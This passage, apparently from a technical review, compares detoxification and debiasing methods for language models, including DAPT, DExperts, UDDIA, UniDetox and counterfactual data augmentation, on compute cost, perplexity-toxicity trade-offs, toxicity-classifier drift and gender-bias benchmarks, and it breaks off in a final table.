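DExperts runs two extra models, which add 4P operations per generated token if each is as large as the base model. Dividing the operations used in DAPT's training by 4P shows that the extra models have used more computation than that training after about 284 million generated tokens.

This calculation leaves out the compute used to train the expert and anti-expert, which is 102 million × 6P, or 612 million × P. Including it lowers the break-even point to about 130 million tokens.

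Using small experts raises the break-even point to 1.6 billion generated tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 16% as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, so two experts of that size add only 0.64P operations per token, and training them takes about 98 million × P operations. The break-even point would be higher still for a larger base model, because DAPT's training compute grows with the base model while the experts can stay small.

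Counting operations understates how long generation takes relative to training. During training, a GPU processes many tokens in parallel, but a model generates a text's tokens one after another, which leaves much of the GPU idle. The table repeats the calculation with Liu and colleagues' measured times and the 30-hour estimate for DAPT.

| Version of DExperts | Break-even point, counting operations | Break-even point, counting GPU time |
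|---|---|---|
| Large experts, full training | 130 million tokens | 4 million tokens |
| Large experts, three minutes of training | 284 million tokens | 9 million tokens |
| Small experts, full training | 1.6 billion tokens | 21 million tokens |

In GPU time, the break-even point comes 30 to 80 times sooner. Liu and colleagues' toxicity test generates 250,000 continuations, totaling up to 5 million tokens, so one run could use up all the GPU time that the fully trained large version saved in training. A server that generates many texts at once would use its GPUs more efficiently, so its break-even point would lie between the two estimates.

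A public service that writes a million 300-token answers a day generates 300 million tokens daily, so it would pass all of these points, even 1.6 billion, in less than a week. For such a service, DAPT's training adds little to the total compute, and the premise that domain-adaptive training takes more compute overall is wrong. For a researcher who needs a few thousand continuations, DExperts takes less compute, especially with briefly trained experts.

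### Larger models and adapters

Larger models make both training and gradient-based generation harder. Wang and colleagues report that their 530-billion-parameter model needs 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each to generate text, but 280 to compute gradients. They argue against PPLM on this basis, because it computes gradients for every token. DAPT also needs gradients, but only during training, so the trained model can generate text on 16 GPUs.

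PPLM may need fewer than 280 GPUs. Those GPUs have about 42 bytes of memory per parameter, while storing a parameter usually takes only two. Ordinary training uses much of the rest to store a gradient and several running averages for each weight, which PPLM doesn't need because it doesn't change the weights. In Yang and colleagues' test on GPT-2 Large, PPLM used only 25% more memory than the base model. That test used short texts and a small model, so the requirement at 530 billion parameters is uncertain.

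Domain-adaptive training reduces toxicity less in larger models for the same number of documents and epochs. DAPT lowered the toxicity probability by 20 percentage points in Wang and colleagues' smallest model and by 10 in the largest, although each training token required about 4,200 times as much computation in the largest. They conclude that large models need more training to unlearn toxic text. For SGEAT on the largest model, two extra epochs increased training computation by 67% and lowered the toxicity probability by only 4 more points, while extra documents doubled the computation and lowered the probability by only 2 more.

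Adapters reduce the storage needed for fine-tuned models. For the largest model, Wang and colleagues' adapters contain roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, or 1% to 2% of the model, depending on whether each layer has one adapter or two. A developer who wants several specialised versions can store a set of adapters for each, at 9 to 18 gigabytes, instead of a full copy of the model at about a terabyte.

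Adapters save less computation than memory. The software can skip the gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces the computation per training token from about 6P to 4P, but it still has to run the whole network forwards and backwards. Training for 50% more epochs would cancel that saving, and Wang and colleagues trained adapters for more epochs than they trained the full model in their 1.3-billion-parameter tests. Adapters also add 1% to 2% to the computation for every generated token.

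Wang and colleagues also tried prefix tuning, which trains vectors that the model processes before the text. It adds about half as many weights as adapters of the same nominal size, but it reduced toxicity less, and a longer prefix slows generation.

### Rewriting the training text

Developers can also pay for detoxification before pretraining. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, propose rewriting toxic passages in a corpus so that a model trained on it never learns from the originals. Their method rewrites each passage in three steps:

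1. A language model with 3 billion parameters receives the passage and an instruction to rewrite it without the toxicity.
2. At each token, a second model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained on toxic text, indicates which tokens to make less probable.
3. The software generates 18 versions, three at each of six temperatures, and keeps the one with the best combined score for low toxicity and similarity to the original.

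The method applies an inference-time technique once, to the training text, so a model trained on the result generates at its normal speed. Shao and colleagues say this reduces the resources needed for later alignment. However, they tested the method by fine-tuning existing models on 640 rewritten passages, a form of domain-adaptive training, and did not pretrain a model on a rewritten corpus.

Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the passages reduced its toxicity probability on ToxiGen from 0.54 to 0.18, while DExperts reduced it to 0.48. The fine-tuning result may be somewhat inflated, because the same classifier, Detoxify, helped choose the rewritten passages and scored the final text. Output perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 with fine-tuning and to 18.1 with DExperts. Fine-tuning also made the text much more repetitive, lowering the score for distinct three-word sequences from 0.46 to 0.22, while DExperts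 left it unchanged.

Rewriting a whole corpus this way would take a lot of compute. Generating 18 versions with 3.5 billion parameters takes about 126 billion operations per token of original text, not counting reading the passage and scoring the versions. Training GPT-2 XL takes about 9 billion operations per token, so rewriting would take 14 times as much compute as one pass of training. If the model being trained had 7 billion parameters, rewriting would take three times as much.

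If only 4% of the text needed rewriting, the compute required would fall to about 56% of a training pass for GPT-2 XL and 12% for the larger model. The developer would first have to score the entire corpus to find that 4%. The rewritten text could then be used to train several models, which would spread the compute across them.

### Reporting cost beside perplexity

Wang and colleagues mark the slower methods in their main results table and name their training hardware, but don't give training times. Yang and colleagues report generation speed and memory use alongside perplexity, and DAPT matches or beats every other method on speed and memory. They don't report the compute needed for training, which their objection relies on. Readers therefore can't work out from either paper how much compute a method would use over its lifetime.

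| Cost | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | The number of texts that people labelled, a classifier scored or a model generated |
| Training | GPU-hours and hardware for every trained component, including borrowed ones and the search for settings |
| Generation | Time per token for a single request and on a fully loaded server, with the average number of attempts |
| Memory | The peak during training and during generation |

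With these figures, a developer can estimate the total cost by multiplying the cost per token by the number of tokens they expect to generate, then adding the one-off costs. Researchers shouldn't include this total in the perplexity score, because a developer with spare GPUs and one with a tight budget would weigh it differently. They could instead plot perplexity against total cost for two or three volumes of text, such as 1 million, 100 million and 10 billion tokens.

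## Comparing methods at equal toxicity

Most detoxification methods have a strength setting, and a weaker setting usually gives lower perplexity but more toxic text. Perplexity therefore means little unless we also know how much toxicity the method removed. In Wang and colleagues' results, DExperts has nearly twice DAPT's held-out perplexity, but it reduced the toxicity probability to 18%, while DAPT reduced it only to 43%. These results don't show which method would have had lower perplexity if both had reduced the toxicity probability to 43%.

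### Trade-off curves and dominance

Researchers draw a trade-off curve by running a method at several strengths and plotting toxicity against perplexity. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If neither dominates, the choice depends on how much extra perplexity a developer would accept for a given fall in toxicity.

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* provides a small example. It tests Reward-Augmented Decoding on GPT-2 Large with 1,199 provocative prompts, at three values of the method's strength setting, β.

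| Method | Average maximum toxicity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| Toxification reversal | 0.334 | 6.63 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, β = 50 | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, β = 75 | 0.159 | 6.25 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, β = 100 | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 5.53 |

With β at 50 or 75, Reward-Augmented Decoding has lower toxicity and lower perplexity than toxification reversal, the method that subtracts a toxic direction inside the network. With β at 100, its perplexity is higher than toxification reversal's. A table that reported only β = 100 would therefore leave the comparison undecided, even though Reward-Augmented Decoding wins easily at a milder setting.

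A curve also lets us compare methods at equal toxicity. By interpolating linearly between Reward-Augmented Decoding's results at β = 75 and β = 100, we estimate that its perplexity is about 6.4 at a toxicity of 0.156. TIDE's perplexity at that toxicity is 5.53.

A dominance check compares toxicity only with toxicity and perplexity only with perplexity, so it doesn't matter that toxicity runs from 0 to 1 while perplexity has no upper limit. The paper says this difference in scale means dominance checks are not straightforward, but it is a problem only when someone combines the two measures into one number.

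### What one row per method can hide

In Liu and colleagues' results for GPT-2 Large, DExperts has much lower toxicity than DAPT but slightly higher perplexity. Its toxicity probability is 12.8% and its output perplexity is 32.41, compared with 36.0% and 31.21 for DAPT. Given the large difference in toxicity, a weaker version of DExperts might beat DAPT on both measures.

We can check this without running a weaker version of DExperts. Suppose a system uses DExperts on a random 41% of prompts and the base model on the rest. The base model has a toxicity probability of 52.0% and a perplexity of 25.45, so the mixture would have a toxicity probability of 36.0%, the same as DAPT's, and a mean perplexity of about 28.3, which is lower than DAPT's. A developer would have little reason to deploy the mixture, but a method with higher perplexity than such a mixture at the same toxicity has a poor trade-off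 on these measures.

DAPT has lower held-out perplexity under the same check. In Wang and colleagues' results, using DExperts on 39% of documents would match DAPT's toxicity probability of 43% but give a held-out perplexity of about 13.2, compared with 10.40 for DAPT.

Lowering DExperts' strength setting, α, could work better than mixing. If the increase in loss grows with the square of α, as in the simplified calculation for random disagreements between the expert and anti-expert, DExperts would match DAPT's perplexity at about 18% of its original strength. A setting that weak seems unlikely to reduce the toxicity probability to 43%, but Wang and colleagues tested only one strength, so their results don't rule it out.

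Their table includes two methods with similarly low toxicity. SGEAT combined with rejection sampling reached a toxicity probability of 21% with a reported held-out perplexity of 11.19, while DExperts reached 18% with 19.87. The 11.19 excludes the effect of rejection sampling, but even an 8% increase would raise it only to about 12. At roughly 20% toxicity, fine-tuning with rejection sampling therefore predicts ordinary text much better than DExperts does.

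### DExperts and UDDIA across their settings

Yang and colleagues plotted trade-off curves for output perplexity on 1,000 prompts. They varied DExperts' α from 1.0 to 2.2 in steps of 0.2 and UDDIA's perplexity threshold from 25 to 50 in steps of 5. DAPT appears as a single point. The toxicity probabilities are not comparable with those in their main results because they generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave each prompt fewer chances to produce toxic text.

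The curves for DExperts and UDDIA cross. If perplexity must stay below 27, close to the base model's level, UDDIA is less toxic. If higher perplexity is acceptable, DExperts with α = 2.0 reaches the lowest toxicity probability. Yang and colleagues chose the limit of 27 to avoid a serious loss of fluency, but a developer who cares more about toxicity could reasonably prefer DExperts.

UDDIA also has an advantage in this plot because its strength setting is itself a limit on perplexity. (In one passage, Yang and colleagues describe the effect of the threshold the wrong way round, but their results show that a lower threshold gives lower perplexity.)

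They also drew a curve for UDDIA without redo by varying the number of layers it adjusts from 3 to 18. Adjusting more layers removed more toxicity but reduced fluency. This curve showed a worse trade-off than the one with redo, but it is the better match for DExperts, which generates each continuation only once and doesn't filter by perplexity.

### Does DAPT have a strength setting?

Yang and colleagues say that DAPT has no setting comparable to α or the redo threshold, and they link this to its "suboptimal" results. Nobody can adjust a finished DAPT model with a single number during generation, but developers can vary the number of training epochs, the number and selection of documents, and the number of weights they train.

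Wang and colleagues used two of these settings to draw trade-off curves for their 530-billion-parameter model. They measured toxicity and held-out perplexity for DAPT on 150,000 documents, DAPT on 50,000 documents and SGEAT on 50,000 documents, each after one, three and five epochs. Early in training, toxicity fell sharply with almost no increase in perplexity. Later the curves flattened, especially for DAPT. Wang and colleagues interpret the flattening as a shift from learning the non-toxic text to overfitting.

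Training SGEAT for two extra epochs raised perplexity by about 5.2% for each percentage point of toxicity probability removed, while adding documents raised it by only about 0.4%. Strengthening SGEAT only by adding epochs would therefore produce a much worse curve of perplexity against toxicity than the method can achieve.

In their tests of adapters, Wang and colleagues also trained the adapters for the two largest models until toxicity was similar to that of the fully fine-tuned model, then compared perplexity. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they instead trained until perplexity was similar, then compared toxicity. With DAPT's documents, adapters gave toxicity probabilities of 45% to 46%, prefix tuning 48% to 50% and full fine-tuning 43%.

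Developers can adjust DAPT's strength, but less conveniently than they can adjust α in DExperts. Changing the training documents requires another training run, though saving the model after each epoch gives several strength settings from one run. DExperts can generate text at any value of α without retraining.

### Averaging perplexity and toxicity

Yang and colleagues propose measuring overall quality by averaging output perplexity and toxicity probability. Their results table doesn't include this average, so we calculated it from their figures. The table below shows it, along with the averages we get if we write toxicity probability as a fraction instead of a percentage, or replace perplexity with its logarithm, the average loss. Lower is better in every column.

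| Method | Toxicity in %, perplexity | Toxicity as a fraction, perplexity | Toxicity in %, log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.7 | 13.0 | 27.6 |
| PPLM | 42.2 | 16.5 | 27.6 |
| DAPT | 33.6 | 15.8 | 19.7 |
| GeDi | 40.9 | 30.1 | 12.9 |
| DExperts | 22.6 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| UDDIA, threshold 40 | 22.1 | 13.5 | 10.2 |
| UDDIA, threshold 30 | 20.8 | 11.4 | 11.0 |

The ranking of the methods changes with the units, even though the generated text stays the same. When toxicity is expressed as a percentage, DExperts ranks far ahead of DAPT. When it is expressed as a fraction, DAPT ranks ahead of DExperts, and the untreated base model comes second overall. When log perplexity is used, DExperts ranks ahead of both versions of UDDIA.

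Averaging toxicity and perplexity sets their relative weight. In the first column, one percentage point of toxicity probability counts as much as one point of perplexity. In the second, eliminating toxicity entirely would offset an increase of less than one point in perplexity. Yang and colleagues give no reason for choosing a particular weighting.

Whether one method dominates another doesn't depend on the units. UDDIA dominates DAPT at both thresholds and has a better average in all three columns. The same is true of DExperts compared with GeDi.

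### UniDetox: turning contrastive decoding into training text

Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UNIDETOX*, combine the two families by using an inference-time method to write text for fine-tuning. UniDetox works as follows:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 XL on about 25,000 examples of hate speech to make a toxic model.
2. Generate text by drawing each token in proportion to its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the toxic model. Exclude tokens that the base model considers much less likely than its top choice.
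3. Fine-tune any language model on the resulting text.

A model fine-tuned on UniDetox's text generates at its normal speed. DExperts needs toxic and base models with the same vocabulary, but UniDetox needs only text for fine-tuning, so the same text generated with GPT-2 can detoxify models with other vocabularies. Lu and colleagues also argue mathematically that UniDetox should work because, to a first approximation, training on its text moves the weights in the opposite direction to training on hate speech.

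The UniDetox paper chose its method's settings on GPT-2 XL and reused them on three larger models. For DExperts and two other methods, it searched each model for the least toxic setting with perplexity no more than 10% above UniDetox's highest result. This is fairer than comparing default settings. The table shows results for prompts about disabilities, which the hate-speech data for the toxic model did not cover. The DExperts version uses an anti-expert but no expert. Another classifier, Detoxify, scored toxicity, and Llama 2 7B was the judge model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

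| Model and method | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B, base | 0.82 | 17.30 | 0.44 | 34.4% |
| DExperts | 0.65 | 28.19 | 0.38 | 35.4% |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 0.17 | 10.62 | 0.30 | 30.2% |
| UniDetox, lower learning rate | 0.56 | 16.57 | 0.42 | 34.1% |
| Falcon 7B, base | 0.53 | 10.69 | 0.46 | 39.3% |
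| DExperts | 0.25 | 28.71 | 0.39 | 37.9% |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 0.27 | 7.85 | 0.25 | 34.0% |
| UniDetox, lower learning rate | 0.39 | 31.61 | 0.36 | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.49 | 8.56 | 0.45 | 41.7% |
| DExperts | 0.35 | 9.91 | 0.41 | 39.7% |
| UniDetox, higher learning rate | 0.26 | 7.70 | 0.27 | 36.3% |
| UniDetox, lower learning rate | 0.45 | 9.04 | 0.42 | 37.3% |

On toxicity and perplexity alone, UniDetox with the higher learning rate dominates DExperts on OPT and Llama 2. On Falcon, DExperts is slightly less toxic but has much higher perplexity. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe UniDetox as the best detoxifier on all three models.

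The other columns make the result less impressive. With the higher learning rate, UniDetox has lower output perplexity than the base model every time, but its text is much more repetitive and its MMLU accuracy falls by 4 to 5 percentage points. Its perplexity is probably low partly because its text is more predictable. If the comparison included diversity and accuracy, no method would dominate on any of the three models.

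The perplexity cap also depends on which UniDetox result sets it. On Falcon, UniDetox had a perplexity of 31.61 at the lower learning rate, which puts the cap for the other methods at about 35. Readers may then compare those methods with UniDetox at the higher learning rate, where its perplexity was 7.85. On OPT, the cap would be about 18, but DExperts had a perplexity of 28.19, perhaps because Lu and colleagues chose its setting on a different set of prompts.

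The same strength setting can have very different effects on different models. At a strength of 1.8, DExperts gave a perplexity of 69.27 on GPT-2 XL but 25.92 on OPT. Task Arithmetic, which subtracts a multiple of the weight changes caused by toxic training, varied even more. With a multiple of 0.14, its perplexity was 25.81 on OPT, 72.77 on Llama 2 and 275.51 on Falcon. Researchers who copy a strength setting from an earlier paper to a new model may therefore be testing a much weaker or stronger version of the method.

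### Plotting reward against KL divergence

Researchers face a similar problem when they compare best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model to produce text that gets a high score, called the reward, and usually penalises it for moving far from the base model. A smaller penalty makes the intervention stronger, as does a larger N in best-of-N sampling. The penalty and N can't be compared directly, so researchers plot the average reward against the KL divergence of the new output distribution from the base model's.

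For detoxification, the reward could be 1 minus the toxicity score. Researchers can estimate the divergence for DAPT or DExperts by generating text, scoring it with both the modified and base models, and averaging the difference in log probability.

Suppose half of a model's continuations are toxic, and a filter allows up to four attempts and returns the last if all four are toxic. Only 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, of the returned continuations are toxic. The divergence is:

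0.9375 × log(0.9375/0.5) + 0.0625 × log(0.0625/0.5) = 0.46 nats

No method can reduce the toxic share from 50% to 6.25% with a smaller divergence than the best-of-4 filter. We could therefore judge DAPT or DExperts by how far its divergence exceeds this minimum at the same toxicity. For best-of-N sampling with N = 4, 0.64 nats is an upper bound, so using it as the exact value would overstate the filter's divergence.

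The plot avoids two problems with perplexity. Word banning has infinite held-out perplexity, but its KL divergence from the base model is finite because the model never generates the banned words. KL divergence also doesn't reward bland text. In the earlier three-word example, the bland model had the lowest output perplexity, but its divergence from the human probabilities is 0.42 nats, compared with zero for a model that matches them.

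However, this divergence measures how unusual the generated text is for the base model, and it is barely affected by what the modified model has stopped writing. If 1% of a model's texts are in a minority dialect and detoxification removes them all, the divergence is only 0.01 nats per text. It also penalizes every change, even if DAPT's text is better written than the base model's. A plot of toxicity against KL divergence is therefore a useful addition, but researchers still need held-out perplexity on different kinds of text.

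### Access to the scoring classifier

A trade-off curve is only as reliable as its toxicity scores. Most of these studies score toxicity with Perspective API, which some methods can also use to choose training text or output.

| Use of Perspective API | Methods |
|---|---|
| None | Word banning, self-debiasing |
| None directly, but trained on comments that Jigsaw released | DExperts (original version), PPLM, UDDIA |
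| To select training text | DAPT, SGEAT, vocabulary shifting, DExperts (Wang and colleagues' version) |
| To check continuations during generation | Rejection sampling, TIDE |

Hartmann and colleagues list DExperts among the methods trained on Perspective API's labels. Wang and colleagues trained their version on those labels, but Liu and colleagues trained the original on comments labelled by people.

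Access to the classifier that scores the test is a resource, much like the extra data in Yang and colleagues' objection. It matters most for methods that check their own output. Suppose half of a model's continuations are toxic, and the classifier misses 10% of toxic text but never flags non-toxic text. If rejection sampling used this classifier with four attempts, toxic output as measured by the same classifier would fall from 45% to 4%, while the true share would fall from 50% to 13%. Measured by a second classifier that also misses 10% of toxic text, but whose errors are unrelated to the first's, the share after sampling would be about 12%.

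TIDE shows a related effect because it stops at a score of 0.5, which is also the paper's cut-off for its toxicity rate (the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5). TIDE's rate is 0.3%, compared with 6.6% for Reward-Augmented Decoding with β at 75, but their average maximum scores are almost the same (0.156 and 0.159). The gap in toxicity rate therefore reflects TIDE's stopping rule more than the toxicity of its text.

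Human ratings partly support Perspective API's ranking of methods. Wang and colleagues had people rate text from 19 models, including versions of DAPT, SGEAT and DExperts, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the models' average human ratings and their average Perspective API scores. But for each prompt, the raters saw only the continuation that Perspective API had scored as most toxic out of 25, so they would probably never have seen a toxic continuation that it missed.

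### Changes in Perspective API's scores

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective API several times, often without announcing it, so a method's toxicity score can change even if its text doesn't. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring text from earlier studies.

The original scores in RealToxicityPrompts dated from 2020 or earlier. When the prompts were rescored in February 2023, the number classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 moved the other way. Some changes corrected obvious mistakes, such as the score for "Are you developing an IoT product", which fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

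Rescoring only the continuations creates a new error by making models look less toxic, partly because the "toxic" group still contains thousands of prompts that the newer classifier rates as harmless. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity rose again, especially on toxic prompts.

Rescoring the continuations behind Yang and colleagues' detoxification results, only months after their paper was accepted, lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%. That drop of 9.6 percentage points is as large as the published gap between UDDIA and DAPT.

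After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods, and DAPT looked less toxic. Yang and colleagues had scored UDDIA themselves but copied the other methods' scores from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, so their table probably mixed classifier versions in a way that favoured UDDIA. Rescoring does not change output perplexity, so the error distorts only the toxicity comparison.

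HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had the same problem within about six months of its launch. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text from its 37 models, the toxicity scores of 13 changed, which led to 24 changes in rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

Researchers can avoid mixing versions of a toxicity scorer by rescoring every method's text at the same time. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* reruns all its baselines for this reason. Rescoring with Perspective API will be impossible after 31 December 2026, when the service closes. Jigsaw accepted requests for access or higher quotas only until February 2026, so researchers without access can no longer get it.

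Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. These scores can serve as a fixed reference for old results, but they can't be used to score a new method's output. For new work, the researchers recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with downloadable weights and a recorded version.

The replacements also have faults. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and that OpenAI may change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users write their own definition of harmful text, so researchers need to publish that definition along with the scores.

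A new method can still be compared fairly with an old one if the old method's continuations are available. Pozzobon and colleagues could rescore DAPT and DExperts because Liu and colleagues had released the continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their continuations, the toxicity scores and the date of scoring, and to treat scores for unreleased text as out of date.

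## The same dispute over methods that reduce social bias

Yang and colleagues' objection also applies to debiasing, which aims to reduce unequal treatment of groups. Unlike toxicity, which can appear in a single sentence, bias only shows up when we compare what a model does with different groups. Yang and colleagues therefore use pairs of prompts that differ only in the group, such as "The man was known for" and "The woman was known for". A model that insults men and women equally often is toxic but, on this definition, unbiased.

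They measure the difference at two levels. Local bias is the distance between the next-token probabilities after the two prompts. Global bias is the difference between the finished continuations, for example in how much respect they show for the person described (called regard).

A model's bias score can improve because the model has become worse at modelling language. Each StereoSet example offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless way to complete a sentence. The stereotype score is the share of examples in which a model gives the stereotypical completion a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. The ideal score is 50%, but Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) point out in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* that a model choosing at random would also score 50%.

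Equal treatment should raise held-out perplexity slightly, because human writing is unbalanced. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) cites an estimate that 70% of gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men. If a model switched from predicting a 70/30 split to an even one, its average loss would rise by 0.08 nats at each choice between a male and a female word. If one token in 50 involved such a choice, perplexity would rise by about 0.2%, so much larger increases are side effects of the method used to reduce bias.

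### Swapped words and dropout

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) is the main training method. Developers swap words that mark social groups in a corpus and train on the result. For example, they change "he" to "she" in a copy of the sentence "the doctor went to the room and he grabbed the syringe". *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) tests a naive version that swaps every gendered word and a more careful one that doesn't swap words that refer to someone with a proper name. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (2020) distinguishes one-sided CDA, which trains an existing model further on only the swapped sentences, from two-sided CDA, which also uses the originals and in that study trains a model from scratch.

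Dropout training leaves the text unchanged. Dropout, a common technique, sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. To reduce bias, researchers raise that share and train the model further. Meade and colleagues report the hypothesis that these interruptions keep the model from learning unwanted associations between words.

### Triggers and projection

On the inference-time side, the debiasing version of Trigger places before the prompt the string that best evens out regard between groups.

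A-INLP removes information about the group from the network's internal representation of the text. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, want to break the link between "man" and "doctor" but keep the one between "surgery" and "doctor". The method has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the group, such as male or female, from the representation.
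2. Project the representation onto the classifier's nullspace, which contains only the directions that the classifier doesn't use. Repeat with new classifiers.
3. At each token, compute a prediction from the projected representation.
4. Combine it with the base model's prediction, giving the new one a weight of α and the old one a weight of 1 − α.

Developers can fix α or let A-INLP set it for each token. To set α, A-INLP averages the strength of group association over the likely next tokens that are associated with a group, weighting each token by its probability. The intervention is then strongest where a biased word is most likely.

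Self-debiasing works as it does for toxicity, except that the added introduction describes discrimination.

### Results for gender bias on GPT-2

Yang and colleagues tested these inference-time methods on the smallest GPT-2, with GPT-2 XL as the judge model. Higher is better for StereoSet's language-modelling score, and lower is better in the other columns.

| Method | Difference in regard | Local bias | Output perplexity | Language-modelling score | WikiText-2 perplexity |
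|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.74 | 15.24 | 11.35 | 68.85 | 39.80 |
| Trigger | 3.01 | 20.99 | 10.63 | 64.81 | 40.52 |
| Self-debiasing | 2.86 | 21.22 | 18.60 | 49.15 | not reported |
| A-INLP, learned α | 3.61 | 16.16 | 18.40 | 68.74 | 117,000,000 |
| UDDIA | 2.28 | 10.89 | 12.66 | 71.75 | 1,963 |

A-INLP raises output perplexity by 62% but multiplies held-out perplexity by about 3 million, to far above the roughly 50,000 that uniform guessing would give. UDDIA's output perplexity is 12% higher than the base model's, and its held-out perplexity is 49 times as high. As with DExperts, truncation kept much of the damage to less likely tokens out of the generated text, since the software sampled only from the 40 most probable tokens (at a temperature of 0.7).

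Yang and colleagues blame out-of-domain training data for the high held-out perplexity of inference-time methods. That explanation is weak for A-INLP, because Liang and colleagues trained its classifier partly on sentences from five text collections, including WikiText-2. Yang and colleagues used the gender projection that Liang and colleagues released.

The way A-INLP combines the two predictions may matter more. If it averaged probabilities, every token would keep at least 1 − α times its original probability, so perplexity could be at most 39.80 / (1 − α). That limit is 99.5 with α fixed at 0.6 and 133 at 0.7, but Yang and colleagues measured 3,622 and 39,656 at those settings. The software must therefore combine the predictions another way, probably by averaging logits, since Liang and colleagues describe the base model's term as logits. An average of logits has no such limit, because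 one very low logit can make a token almost impossible. Averaging probabilities instead would cap A-INLP's held-out perplexity without any new data.

Trigger is also a problem for the argument about data. Yang and colleagues group it with domain-adaptive training because it uses extra data, but for gender that data was labelled sentences and lists of names, from which the model learns nothing about encyclopedia articles. Trigger's held-out perplexity is close to the base model's because a short string at the start of a passage barely changes later predictions.

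Human ratings of A-INLP conflict. Yang and colleagues' three raters gave its fluency 2.03 out of 5, compared with 4.03 for GPT-2 and 3.82 for UDDIA. Liang and colleagues' raters, who saw outputs for prompts about religion, gave its clarity 4.93, close to GPT-2's 4.97. The method may therefore work better on some prompts than on others. Yang and colleagues found that A-INLP raised GPT-2 Large's output perplexity from 24.57 to 87.04 on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that mention gender.

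As in their detoxification test, Yang and colleagues report no held-out result for a model given further training, so their debiasing table doesn't compare further training with inference-time methods either.

### A survey with both families

Meade and colleagues did make that comparison. They tested CDA, dropout, self-debiasing and two projection methods on GPT-2 and three masked language models (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa), which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. One projection method was INLP, on which A-INLP is based. The other was SentenceDebias, which subtracts a "gender direction" from a sentence's representation.

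CDA and dropout each involved 2,000 training steps on text from the same tenth of English Wikipedia. The projection methods also used Wikipedia, but a quarter as much text. Only self-debiasing used no extra text.

Meade and colleagues measured perplexity on a tenth of WikiText-2. For BERT they used pseudo-perplexity, which hides each token in turn and scores the model's prediction of it, so the BERT and GPT-2 figures cannot be compared. The table gives results for gender debiasing.

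| Method | GPT-2: perplexity | GPT-2: language-modelling score | GPT-2: stereotype score | BERT: pseudo-perplexity | BERT: language-modelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.16 | 91.01 | 62.65 | 4.47 | 84.17 |
| CDA | 35.34 | 90.36 | 64.02 | 4.10 | 83.08 |
| Dropout | 37.37 | 90.40 | 63.35 | 4.20 | 83.04 |
| Self-debiasing | 31.91 | 89.07 | 60.84 | 5.49 | 84.09 |
| INLP | 42.53 | 91.62 | 60.17 | 6.15 | 80.63 |
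| SentenceDebias | 65.49 | 87.43 | 56.05 | 4.48 | 84.20 |

On GPT-2, self-debiasing has lower perplexity than either training method, and it reduces the stereotype score while they increase it. This reverses the usual perplexity ranking for toxicity on held-out text. On BERT, the training methods have the lowest pseudo-perplexity, and self-debiasing raises it by 23%. The perplexity ranking of the two families therefore depends on the base model.

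Meade and colleagues used the introduction "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender:" to score self-debiasing on the test text. They had to leave the method out of two of the survey's other tests because one examines a model's internal representations, which self-debiasing doesn't change, and the other requires fine-tuning the model on new tasks.

Meade and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between perplexity and the language-modelling score. For GPT-2, that correlation comes from SentenceDebias, which is worst on both measures. Among the other five GPT-2 models, higher perplexity goes with a slightly higher score. INLP has the best language-modelling score, although its perplexity is 41% above the base model's.

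The two studies also differ on self-debiasing. Yang and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-2's language-modelling score by 20 points, whereas Meade and colleagues found a drop of only 2. Part of the difference may be because Yang and colleagues averaged scores from two StereoSet tasks, while Meade and colleagues used one.

### Training on the same text without the swaps

CDA makes it easy to separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of extra training. A researcher can train a second copy of the base model on the same sentences, for the same number of steps, without swapping any words. The change in loss then splits into two parts:

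change under CDA = (unswapped copy − base model) + (CDA − unswapped copy)

The first part is the effect of further training on that text, and the second is the effect of the swaps. Detoxification has no equally simple control, because DAPT debiases or detoxifies by choosing different documents, which makes the effect of the selection harder to separate from the effect of the extra text.

Meade and colleagues' dropout model is close to this control because they trained it on unswapped Wikipedia text for the same number of steps as the CDA model, though with more dropout. The table compares the two methods on GPT-2. The association test, SEAT, measures how strongly a model's representations link group words with concepts such as career and family. A score of zero means no link.

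| Measure | Base model | CDA | Dropout, no swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 30.16 | 35.34 | 37.37 |
| Association test, gender | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
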